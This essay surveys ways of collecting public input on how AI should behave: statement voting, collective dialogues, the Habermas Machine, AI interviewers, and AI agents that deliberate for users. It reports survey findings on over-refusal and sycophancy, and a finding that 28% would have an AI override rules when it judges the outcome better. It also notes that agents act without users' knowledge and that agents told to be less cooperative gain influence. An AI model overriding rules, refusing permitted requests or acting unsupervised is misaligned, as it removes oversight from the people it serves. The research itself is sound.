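People can also vote by choosing the better of two statements at a time. Polis can show that people agree with 50 things, but choosing between pairs shows which of them they care about most. In June 2023, CIP used All Our Ideas, a wiki survey that works this way, to ask 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure as developers make AI safe. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, the top-ranked statement was about avoiding overreliance on AI systems that people don't fully understand, and worries about overbearing regulation ranked lowest. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results, and six participants later discussed them with the company.

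A collective dialogue gives participants more guidance. They learn about an issue, answer open questions in their own words, and then vote on a sample of other people's answers. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used Remesh, a platform that predicts how each person would have voted on the answers they didn't see. GPT-4 turned the answers with broad support into draft rules, experts revised them, and new groups of participants commented and voted on the result.

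The researchers ran this process three times, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took two weeks and involved more than 1,500 Americans, who wrote about 5,000 answers and cast nearly 100,000 votes. A run cost around $10,000, or about $7 per participant, which is far cheaper than a citizens' assembly. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final policies, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers checked, including supporters of each political party.

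*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) later reported even higher support, this time on how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health. About 600 people helped choose objectives, such as outcomes the model should bring about or avoid, and seven mental health experts worked out rules to achieve them. The sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support, compared with 76% for an earlier mental health policy. The researchers suggest that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. Dividing the work this way may be sensible, but some of the near-unanimity comes from leaving the difficult choices to the experts.

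Konya and colleagues also measured consensus differently. They divided people by traits such as age, religion and party, and scored each statement by its support in the least favourable group. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in another scores 0.50, and one with 86% in every group scores 0.86 however many groups there are. Since the organisers choose the groups in advance, the score doesn't depend on an unstable clustering, but it can miss a disagreement that cuts across all of those traits.

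CIP now runs collective dialogues regularly. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people from around 70 countries spend 15 to 60 minutes on questions about AI, according to CIP's *Global Dialogues* and a reply on its blog. The total number of participants is unclear. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 people over seven rounds, while its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, reports over 10,000 in six dialogues in 2025. The lower figure fits better with rounds of about 1,000 people.

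Some of the findings bear directly on how models should behave. For example, 73.1% of participants wanted to actively discourage children from becoming attached to AI, and 28% thought an AI should go against existing rules or authorities when it determines that doing so would bring better results. CIP says Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. But these headline findings are overall percentages, as in an ordinary poll. They don't show which statements opposing groups agreed on, though showing this is supposed to be the method's advantage.

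### Early statements get more votes

Small and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of a statement matters. Every participant can see a statement posted at the start, but only late arrivals and returning voters can see one added near the end. Only about 8.5% of the participants in Gelauff's data demonstrably returned for a second session.

A late statement doesn't automatically get a lower score, because the score depends on the share of voters who agree, not their number. But Polis adjusts for small numbers by estimating the share as (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2), which pulls the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. If three people in each of two groups vote on a late statement and all agree, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and falls below Anthropic's cutoff. With five unanimous votes in each group, it scores 0.73 and passes. A late statement therefore needs only a few more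 votes to overcome the adjustment, but this also means that ten people may be enough to put a principle into a constitution.

The routing lottery is a bigger concern because it undermines the assumption that a random selection of people votes on each statement. It gives new statements extra exposure, but if the first few voters pass on one, it may rarely appear again. It also favours popular statements. Gelauff calculates from the formula that, after ten votes, a statement everyone agrees with is 121 times as likely to appear next as an equally divisive one that everyone rejects. This makes sense if the aim is to find consensus quickly, but it gives an unpopular idea few chances to recover from an unlucky start.

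Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis ignore these priorities and choose statements with equal probability. Gelauff points out that researchers could compare conversations from this period with others to find out how much the routing affects the results.

Organisers can reduce both problems by collecting statements first, closing the list, and then asking new people to vote on it in random order. Konya and colleagues did something similar when they put their finished policies to a fresh sample. The disadvantage is that the final voters cannot add statements of their own.

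### Moderators decide what people see

Participants in the conversations that Gelauff could classify submitted 37,366 statements, and moderators rejected 45% of them. Fewer than half of all the statements submitted reached another participant. Polis doesn't tell people whether moderators accepted their statement, so someone whose statement was rejected may believe that thousands of people considered it.

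There are good reasons to moderate. Without moderation, Anthropic's experiment would have had only 34 votes per statement instead of up to 139, and participants would have spent much of their time on duplicates. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, also warn that hateful posts can discourage people from taking part. And moderators don't seem to remove statements mainly because people dislike them. When Gelauff compared rejected statements with others in the same conversation, the rejected ones drew noticeably more passes but not significantly more disagreement. That fits with moderators removing confusing or off-topic statements, although the comparison only covers rejected statements that had received at least ten votes before they were removed.

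But some of these decisions are about substance. Anthropic's moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Whether an AI should report its users is still a serious question about values, and the participants might have wanted to answer it. The organisers had at least set their criteria in advance, and they published the data. Someone independent of the company could also moderate the statements, or check a sample of the rejected ones.

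### Voters don't exchange reasons

Supporters of deliberation may object that a person can vote on 38 statements without giving a reason, hearing a reply or finding out why anyone disagrees. Goldberg and colleagues, who include one of Polis's developers, accept that such voting systems usually lack the depth of reasoning of face-to-face discussion. Huang and colleagues also say that letting participants deliberate could have produced a more reflective result.

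Small and colleagues deliberately left out replies so that individuals couldn't drag the conversation off topic. People can still include a reason in a statement if it fits within 140 characters. There is also some evidence that voters stop to think, though the effect is small. Gelauff found that people took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority, even on statements of similar length and controversy, but the difference was less than a second because each vote took roughly eight or nine seconds.

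Without discussion, nobody has to reconcile conflicting views. When Konya and colleagues asked how an AI should handle vaccine questions on which doctors disagree, 55% of participants agreed that it should give people all the available information, and 55% agreed that it should "just steer clear of the topic all together". At least a tenth of the participants must have agreed with both, unless the software predicted some of the votes incorrectly. In a conversation, somebody would probably have pointed out the contradiction.

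Many supporters therefore treat statement voting as preparation for deliberation. Austria's climate assembly met over six weekends in 2022 while more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that fed into its work. In Taiwan, 44 people attended a workshop on AI regulation three days after the online vote. The assembly or workshop can then concentrate on the disagreements the votes revealed, but most voters still never hear each other's reasons.

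## The case for letting AI read and write for the group

Statement voting reduces reading by limiting each contribution to a sentence or two, which leaves little room for reasons. With an AI mediator, people could write at length and still read very little. If 1,000 people each write 50 words, the model reads all 50,000 and drafts a statement of perhaps 100 words. Each participant then reads for less than half a minute instead of three and a half hours.

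### What supporters want AI to do

Enríquez and colleagues think AI could do much of the work that limits the size of deliberations. A model can prompt people to reflect before they answer, summarize thousands of contributions, and step in when someone is abusive or dominates the discussion. Doubling the size of an assembly requires roughly twice as many human facilitators, but a model only needs more computation. The cost of that computation has fallen about tenfold a year for the same quality of output.

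Supporters of AI assistance cite several experiments in which it worked. Argyle and colleagues had a language model suggest rephrasings to people arguing about politics. The participants understood each other better, and their views on policy didn't shift. Behrendt and colleagues found that more people took part on a participation platform called adhocracy+ when a tool recommended comments to them. This result is the most relevant to overload, because a good recommendation saves people from searching through all the other comments.

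None of these tools draws conclusions for the group, and Enríquez and colleagues think none should. They would keep AI at a distance from formal decisions, have people check what it writes, and offer several options instead of a single recommendation. They worry that people who leave their thinking to a model will get worse at thinking. They also point out that people tend to see an AI that agrees with them as unbiased, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a mediator is fair.

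On one view, AI can safely find agreement among positions people have already written, but AI that writes the consensus itself may replace deliberation. By that standard, Polis is safe, but the Habermas Machine is doubtful because it writes the statements. The seriousness of the concern depends on how much control participants keep over the text.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure from a 2024 study, in which small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

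1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. Members never talk to each other directly.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, judging from what that member wrote. The software turns these predictions into a ranking for each person.
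4. The software combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, to find the strongest candidates.
5. Members rank candidate statements themselves, and the group receives the winner.
6. Members write critiques of the winner. The model drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the selection starts again.
7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

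The whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to an election with predicted votes. Few people would want to rank 32 similar paragraphs, but a model can make the 160 predictions needed for a group of five almost immediately. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that this simulated election was the main reason people liked the statements. The predicting model, trained on rankings from earlier participants, did better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training.

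### An example with three people

Suppose Amira, Ben and Chloe discuss whether a chatbot should point out flaws in a user's plan when the user hasn't asked for criticism. Amira thinks it always should, because silence could cost people their savings. Ben thinks adults can ask for criticism if they want it. Chloe would like a warning, but only about serious problems. The model drafts three candidates:

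- **A:** The chatbot should point out every flaw it notices.
- **B:** The chatbot should do what the user asked and briefly mention any serious flaw.
- **C:** The chatbot should criticise a plan only if the user asks.

The second model predicts that Amira would rank them A, B, C, that Ben would rank them C, B, A, and that Chloe would rank them B, A, C. Each statement has one first place, so an ordinary vote would end in a tie. The Schulze method compares the statements two at a time instead:

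| Comparison | Amira prefers | Ben prefers | Chloe prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | B | B wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | C | B | B wins 2–1 |
| A or C | A | C | A | A wins 2–1 |

Statement B beats both others and wins. Ben might then write that "serious" could mean anything. A revised statement could limit the warning to risks to the user's health or finances, and the three of them would choose between the two versions.

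Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of seven, A might beat B by 5–2 and B beat C by 5–2, while C beats A by 4–3. The Schulze method joins these wins into chains and scores each chain by its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has 5 votes at every link, but C's direct win over A has only 4, so A ranks above C. A also beats B with 5 votes, while B's only chain to A includes C's 4-vote win, so A ranks above B too and wins overall.

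The outcome depends on the predictions being right. If the model wrongly predicted that Chloe would rank the statements A, B, C, statement A would beat each of the others 2–1. Participants can correct some of these mistakes when they rank statements themselves, but they can't bring back a statement that the software has already discarded. Tessler and colleagues warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions in real time.

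Rankings have an advantage over averaged scores, which reward people for exaggerating. If the software averaged scores out of ten, Ben could lower statement A's average more by sounding furious than by calmly disagreeing. In a ranking, his last place for A counts the same either way. He could still misrepresent his order of preference, and Tessler and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how well the system would cope with this when real decisions are at stake.

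### What the 2024 study found

The researchers trained the system with 2,110 people in Britain, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. The sample was reasonably close to the British population but included too few people over 65. The researchers later replicated their main findings with a demographically representative British sample.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and saw them as more impartial. The machine also wrote its statements in seconds, while the humans took several minutes. But the humans were only playing mediators for the study, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform an experienced professional who can talk to the parties in person.

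The critiques helped too. Participants preferred the revised statements even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort spent on them. In surveys afterwards, most felt they had influenced the result, and almost none reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

Groups were less divided after the process than before it. That would be useful for a council with a deadline, but it doesn't show that people's judgement improved, since a group can also converge on a mistake. The researchers checked whether bias in the statements was shifting people's opinions in one direction and found no statistical relationship.

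The researchers compared the meaning of each group statement with the opinions of the majority and minority in that group. The first statements weighted the two sides roughly in proportion to their size. Surprisingly, the statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. This may be because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it, so their critiques give the model more material for the revision.

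Some people will welcome this as protection for minorities, while others will see it as a departure from equality. Tessler and colleagues note that organisers can change the rule for combining the rankings to give minorities more or less influence. The minority in a group of five is one or two people. A statement can easily accommodate one dissenter out of five, but accommodating 40 different dissenting views out of 1,000 is much harder. Other experiments have found that language models tend to under-represent minority opinions in summaries.

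The groups had at most five members. If the other four each wrote 50 words, a participant could read them all in less than a minute. The study showed that AI can write statements people like, but it didn't show that AI can solve the problem of scale, because nobody in the study was overloaded.

### From five people to a thousand

The amount of text is no longer the main obstacle. Tessler and colleagues report that the amount a leading language model can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. The harder problem is judging whether the group statement is any good. Anyone can check a statement against five opinions, but with 1,000, a participant can't easily tell whether the model has left out an argument or invented one without doing the reading that the mediator was supposed to save them.

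Tessler and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which the 1,000 people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of the common ground at each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and combine the ten results into a final statement. This would produce 111 group statements, but each participant would need to read only three: one from their own table, one from their cluster of tables and the final one. They could check the first against what they had said, and see how the text changed in the other two.

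This seems better than putting 1,000 opinions into a model and trusting the output. But a view can get lost between rounds. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 participants share an opinion. If organisers assign seats at random, about a third of the tables will have nobody who holds it, and only about seven tables will have three or more people who do. If the other tables treat a lone dissenter as an exception and leave the opinion out, it will barely appear in the second round. The extra weight that minorities received after the critiques might prevent this, but someone would have to test it.

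It is also unclear who should approve the statements at the higher levels. The second model predicts a person's opinion from what they wrote, but the people at a table don't share a single opinion. Organisers could ask all 1,000 people to rank the final candidate statements, which would be easy enough. They could also let each table choose a delegate, but that would bring back the problem of deferring to someone else.

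In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues still present the hierarchy as an idea that needs testing in real settings. In the closest larger example, Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft rules from the answers of more than 1,500 people. But votes had already identified the popular answers and experts revised the drafts, so GPT-4's task was easier than that of a mediator working from 1,000 unsorted opinions.

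Other AI systems could help with the checking. In an earlier experiment, people found more flaws in summaries when a model flagged possible problems. Organisers could also show randomly chosen participants their own opinion beside the group statement and ask whether anything important is missing. That would take each participant a minute or two, and it wouldn't depend on a second model correctly assessing the first one's work.

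### Volpe's objection to optimising for consensus

Volpe objects that optimising for consensus conflicts with deliberation. When people deliberate, they test each other's reasons and may find that they disagree more deeply than they had thought. A system that selects the statement most people will accept favours wording that hides such disagreements.

Suppose that in the three-person example the model had also drafted "The chatbot should be honest and treat users with respect." Amira, Ben and Chloe might all rank it first. It would then win every comparison 3–0, but the company that asked them would still not know whether its chatbot should mention a flaw in somebody's business plan.

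Tessler and colleagues accept that seeking endorsement from a large group could produce short, bland statements, although the ones in their small groups were informative. They reply that people can find common ground without agreeing on the answer, for example by accepting something for the sake of the conversation even if they don't deeply believe it. A mediator could also report where the group agrees and disagrees, which would give people an agenda for further discussion or a vote. People may accept a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. The machine's statements are also only proposals, which participants can criticise or reject.

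This reply is a good defence of a mediator that organisers have instructed to report disagreement, but a weaker one of the version in the 2024 study, which wrote statements of shared belief in the style of "We believe". To guard against blandness, organisers could show participants a sample conversation, ask what a statement implies the chatbot should do, and send the statement back for revision if people who endorsed it give opposite answers.

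Another part of the objection is harder to answer. Members of a Habermas Machine group read a statement about what they have in common, but they don't question each other or have to answer a particular person's argument. Many participants said they had learned about other viewpoints, so some reasons do reach other members. People may also be franker when nobody is there to judge them. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not build the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet in person. A compromise could fail later if the people who have to carry it out don't trust each other.

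### Interviewing 80,508 people one at a time

An AI interviewer questions each participant separately, and researchers then look for patterns in the answers, so the group doesn't need to agree on anything. Anthropic (2025) introduced its version, Anthropic Interviewer, with a trial on 1,250 professionals. Researchers give the system, which runs on Claude, a research goal. It drafts an interview plan for them to edit, then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to their replies. Researchers then use Claude to analyse the transcripts, and another AI tool identifies and counts recurring themes.

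For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part in an interview. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages. If these lasted as long as the interviews in the trial, they total 13,000 to 20,000 hours, which would take one full-time human interviewer about a decade. Participants didn't have to read anyone else's contribution.

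The interviews also went beyond some people's first answers. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what being more productive would let them do, they talked about their families or free time. One Colombian office worker had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A fixed questionnaire might have recorded only the wish to work faster. But asking about someone's underlying hope implies that they should have one, and some people may have come up with a nobler purpose because they were asked.

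Qualitative researchers writing in Social Science Space (2026) question whether a model without lived experience can connect with people well enough to understand their worlds. Anthropic's published quotations suggest that some people, including a soldier in Ukraine and a woman grieving for her mother, were willing to tell such a model a great deal. Their willingness to talk doesn't show that the model understood them, though, and people who dislike confiding in an AI had little reason to accept the invitation.

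### What the percentages measure

Claude put each person's main wish into a single category. The most common were professional excellence (18.8%), personal transformation (13.7%), and life management (13.5%). A person's concerns could go into several categories, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

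The figures for hopes and worries aren't comparable, because each person is counted under only their main hope but under every worry they raise. Someone who mainly wants more time with their children, for example, counts only under time even if they also hope AI will cure cancer. So although 9.4% of people have societal transformation as their main wish and 14.7% worry about governance, worry about governance isn't necessarily more widespread than hope for society.

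Anthropic's own results show the effect of this choice. Only 11.1% of people had free time as their main wish, but 50% mentioned saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview. For learning, the figures were 8.4% and 33%. The categories don't match exactly, but the gaps are large enough to show that a single label hides much of what people said.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and "for you" invites a personal wish. In a separate survey, Anthropic asked Americans to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% included curing disease. The two studies differ in several ways, including who took part, so the wording can't explain all of the difference in answers. But a company that read only the interviews could underestimate how much people care about medical research.

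With 80,508 people, random sampling error would be only about 0.3 percentage points, but other errors are likely to be much larger. The participants were active Claude users who volunteered, so they probably like AI more than most people do. About 23,000 lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. The interviewer also asked for positive visions first, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have put in less effort by the time they reached their concerns.

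Anthropic excluded people who didn't answer the question about concerns. Particle.news' *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* puts the number of responses before filtering at 112,846. If that is right, the published results leave out 29% of responses. In the most extreme case, where none of the excluded people worried about unreliability, the share who did would fall from 26.7% to 19%. The true effect is probably smaller, but people who give up halfway through an interview are especially relevant to a study of disengagement.

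Classifier errors could distort the rarer views most. As a made-up example, suppose the classifier misses 10% of the people who have a concern and wrongly attributes it to 5% of those who don't. A concern that 25% of people have would be reported as about 26%, but one that only 2% have would be reported as 6.7%, more than three times too high. The published figure for existential risk is also 6.7%. It may well be accurate, but the example shows why it helps to have people read a random sample of transcripts for each category, especially the small ones.

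In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude also inferred people's occupations from what they happened to mention, and could infer the career stage of only about half of them. Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with surveys that ask about these things directly. That is sensible, because the interviews are better at revealing what people might care about than at measuring how many people do.

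### Interviewees don't hear each other

With an AI interviewer, participants don't have to read each other's contributions, but they also don't exchange reasons. In the December study, 11.7% of people worried that AI is too restricted, for instance because it blocks legitimate requests, and 10.8% worried that it is too agreeable and encourages delusions. People with these different worries might have learned from each other, or worked out together when a chatbot should refuse and when it should simply disagree. Instead, they told Claude separately, and Anthropic has to decide how to balance their views.

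Participants could find out what the others had said when Anthropic published its findings in March 2026, after the interviews had ended. One participant, who wrote a blog post called *anthropic research subject #80,508*, thought the results were "about what you'd expect". A participant who was surprised by them would have had no chance to change their answer.

Anthropic says it uses the interview responses for research and to improve its models and services. It also announced a follow-up on whether Claude makes people's lives better, and Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) later examined that subject among about 2,000 users. The interviews were a form of consultation, which can be valuable, but the participants didn't deliberate.

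Organisers could combine the two kinds of system. An interviewer could help people work out what they think, and a mediator could draft statements from the transcripts for participants to criticise and then vote on. Tessler and colleagues leave opinion gathering outside the Habermas Machine, but they suggest that AI could ask people clarifying questions before a group meets, which might help those who find it hard to put their views into words. They also warn that a one-to-one conversation can build rapport, which makes manipulation easier. The combination would take each person about half an hour, with 15 minutes for the interview and 15 for the statements, but it would work only if people were willing to join a process run by AI.

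## The case for sending an AI representative in one's place

Half an hour for an interview and a mediated discussion is reasonable for one question, but a model constitution raises many. Someone who wanted a say on 200 of them would need 50 hours, even at the 15 minutes per question that the Habermas Machine took. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *HABERMOLT* that mediators speed up the organisers' work, while participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This slightly understates how much mediators help participants, since they remove most of the reading, but writing and coming back still take time.

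An AI representative would learn a person's views and then take part in the deliberation in their place. Researchers build "digital twins", models meant to reproduce what a particular person would say. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes twins that institutions use to forecast someone's behaviour from twins that act in the person's name. Acting in the person's name is riskier, because a twin's mistake then counts as the person's own contribution.

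There is good evidence that making participation easier doesn't always attract people. Vanguard, an asset manager, let small investors choose a policy for how it would vote their shares, instead of studying each proposal. Only 2% of those eligible opted in, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. They propose AI representatives that would learn each investor's preferences and vote on every proposal. But investors who didn't choose from a short list of policies may also be unwilling to sit for an interview about their preferences.

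AI representatives could also take part in discussions closed to most people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, suggest using them for technical subjects that would take people a long time to learn, and for decisions that depend on information a company can't share. They haven't tested either use yet.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It works as follows:

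1. The agent interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what seems worth recording.
2. These notes form a memory, a plain text document that the agent uses in every deliberation.
3. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which its memory seems sufficient. The user may not know about it. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.
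4. The agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions forbid hedging and presenting both sides, but allow it to say that it has no clear position.
5. The agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a consensus statement if an important position is missing.
6. Each agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. When a new statement arrives, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next update theirs.
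7. Once a week, the site emails each user about one recent action by their agent, the one that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.
8. The user can edit or withdraw the opinion, or ask the agent to rewrite it. They can also change the memory and the rankings. The software then recalculates the winner.

The total amount of reading still grows with the square of the number of participants, but computers do it. A user could take part through just the first interview and one email a week.

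### Agents that sound alike

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents gave 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same in content. The 766 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745. The 33 that agents wrote after an interview on the topic were more varied, with an average of 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting users began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

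Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were defaulting to the model's own assumptions about a topic, and this seems likely. Agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747 across 107 opinions). Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions either. But 33 opinions is a small sample, and users who agree to an extra interview may already have more unusual views. Some of the repetition could also come from the instructions, which require every agent to open with a clear claim.

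Language models also lack variety when they don't represent anyone in particular. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five models, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models began with about a third of the diversity of human groups. Their views then moved further apart during deliberation, whereas human participants' views usually move closer together.

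Habermolt's consensus statements have a different problem, which is that they tend to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges decided whether each agent's user would prefer the statement to a baseline that a single model had written. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on it, from 1 to 5. Three of the ten methods show the trade-off:

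| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Single model, baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both as representative and as actionable as possible, because every concrete detail gives someone a reason to object. Both judges predicted that specificity would reduce support, but they differed on how much. The GPT judge predicted that most users would reject the specific statement, while the Claude judge predicted that nearly all of them would prefer it to the baseline, so it would be better to ask the users.

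### When an agent counts as a good representative

A representative could copy everything its principal (the person it represents) would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, think this standard asks too much in one way and too little in another. An agent doesn't need to copy someone's spelling or tone if these have no effect on the decision. But small differences in what it says can add up over several rounds and change the result. They therefore judge representatives by whether the group reaches an outcome as good for its members as the one they would have reached themselves. In simplified form, the shortfall is

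gap = max *L*(E[*Q*(ω)], E[*Q*(ω′)]).

Here ω is the outcome when people take part themselves and ω′ is the outcome when representatives take part for them. *Q* gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over the possible outcomes, and *L* measures the difference between the two sets of values. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and valuations under consideration, so a good representative has to work even in the worst case.

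Suppose Ben wants a chatbot to criticise a plan only if the user asks. His representative could make the point more politely than he would and still get him the same result. But if it left out "only if the user asks", he could lose the argument, even if it copied his tone perfectly.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from 2,290 people in Britain who had used the Habermas Machine in groups of three to five. They trained models to write the participants' critiques of a draft statement, then tested the models on people who weren't in the training data. Replacing one person's critique, or the whole group's, with a model's made little or no difference to how much participants would have agreed with the final statement. However, another model estimated that agreement, and the participants had written their original opinions themselves. So the experiment shows that a model can do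 one step of the process after the person has explained their view.

The standard also becomes easier to meet as groups grow. When the researchers replaced only one critique, even untrained models led to similar final statements, probably because the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques. In a group of 1,000, a representative could get its principal's view completely wrong and hardly affect the outcome. Organisers would need to test what happens when they replace all participants at once, or all those who hold a particular minority view. If representatives all make the same mistake, as Habermolt's similar opinions suggest they might, the errors won't cancel out.

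### How well models predict one person's views

Some of the best results come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict their answers to other questions, on subjects such as politics, religion and family:

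| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, race and party were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and how consistently people answered the same questions themselves. A shorter interview might work almost as well, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of the transcript.

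Other researchers are much more skeptical. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of their AI twins across 164 outcomes, even though the twins had each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found across four datasets that models mostly predict the average answer to each question. In all four, assuming that everyone gave the average answer worked better than using the model.

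People's inconsistency doesn't explain why the model predicts individual answers poorly. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Most of it reflected how a particular person felt about a particular question. The model recovered about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. The model did better on ten questions about support for policies, recovering roughly a quarter, and those questions are closer to what a representative would face about AI.

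The studies disagree partly because they used different models and different information about people, and partly because they measure different things. Suppose 80% of users want a chatbot to mention flaws in their plans. A representative that always says yes is right for them and wrong for the other 20%. Park and colleagues found that their best simulations matched the actual person more often than they matched a generic simulation (73% against 64%), so the simulations weren't only reproducing the most common answer. Still, organisers should report accuracy separately for people whose views are uncommon.

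An AI representative may not have to be very accurate to improve on what people have now. César Hidalgo's 2018 idea of "augmented democracy" starts from the problem that voters have to choose between parties' bundles of policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazilians who chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. Models predicted their choices more accurately than the assumption that people support everything their own side proposes. Elected representatives often do no better than this assumption, even though it is a low standard.

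*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test that the Collective Intelligence Project is building from its surveys on AI. Models predict how a group, such as young urban women in the United States, would answer a new question. A model could do well on this test and still misrepresent any particular woman in the group.

### Who supervises the representatives

Defenders of delegation can accept that agents make mistakes, because users can correct them at any time. Supervising an agent also takes less time than taking part. If checking an opinion takes two minutes, a user would need half an hour to check all 15 that the average Habermolt agent has written. Fifteen sessions with the Habermas Machine would take nearly four hours.

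But few people check. Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the figures don't separate them from people who had forgotten their agent existed. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that shareholders who delegate everything could become even less engaged and, over time, less able to understand the decisions. People would then be failing to supervise their agents rather than failing to take part, which is harder to notice because the agents keep submitting opinions.

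Users may be satisfied with agents that misrepresent them, so their satisfaction is not proof of accuracy. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain design agents to represent them on home energy, and 10 of them strongly agreed that their agent did this well. But when the people and their agents answered new questions separately, the results were mixed. The agents' answers were more uniform and decisive than the people's, and the agents never chose "neither", which the people sometimes did. Fell calls this design process an "overtrust engine" because people see their agent improve as they correct it but never see how similar it is to everyone else's. The sample is too small to show how common this problem is.

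Habermolt's weekly email helps only a little. It covers one action, which a model selects by comparing the agent's actions with the stored memory. If the memory is wrong, an action that repeats the mistake will look correct. Correcting the memory also doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere, so users with the most active agents have the most to fix.

People who do pay attention might gain an unfair advantage. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget between AI safety priorities. Agents had more influence on the result if their instructions told them to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. So a few users who learn to give such instructions could outweigh those who keep the default settings. Organisers could limit message length, but uncooperative behaviour would be harder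 to limit.

In a second experiment, 746 people tried three ways of contributing to a budget. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues say representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on these ratings it closed only a little over half. When people took part themselves, the other four members of the discussion were AI agents, so it was not an ordinary discussion. One participant felt that their own agent "was steamrolled", while another found it hard to keep up with the bots when taking part directly.

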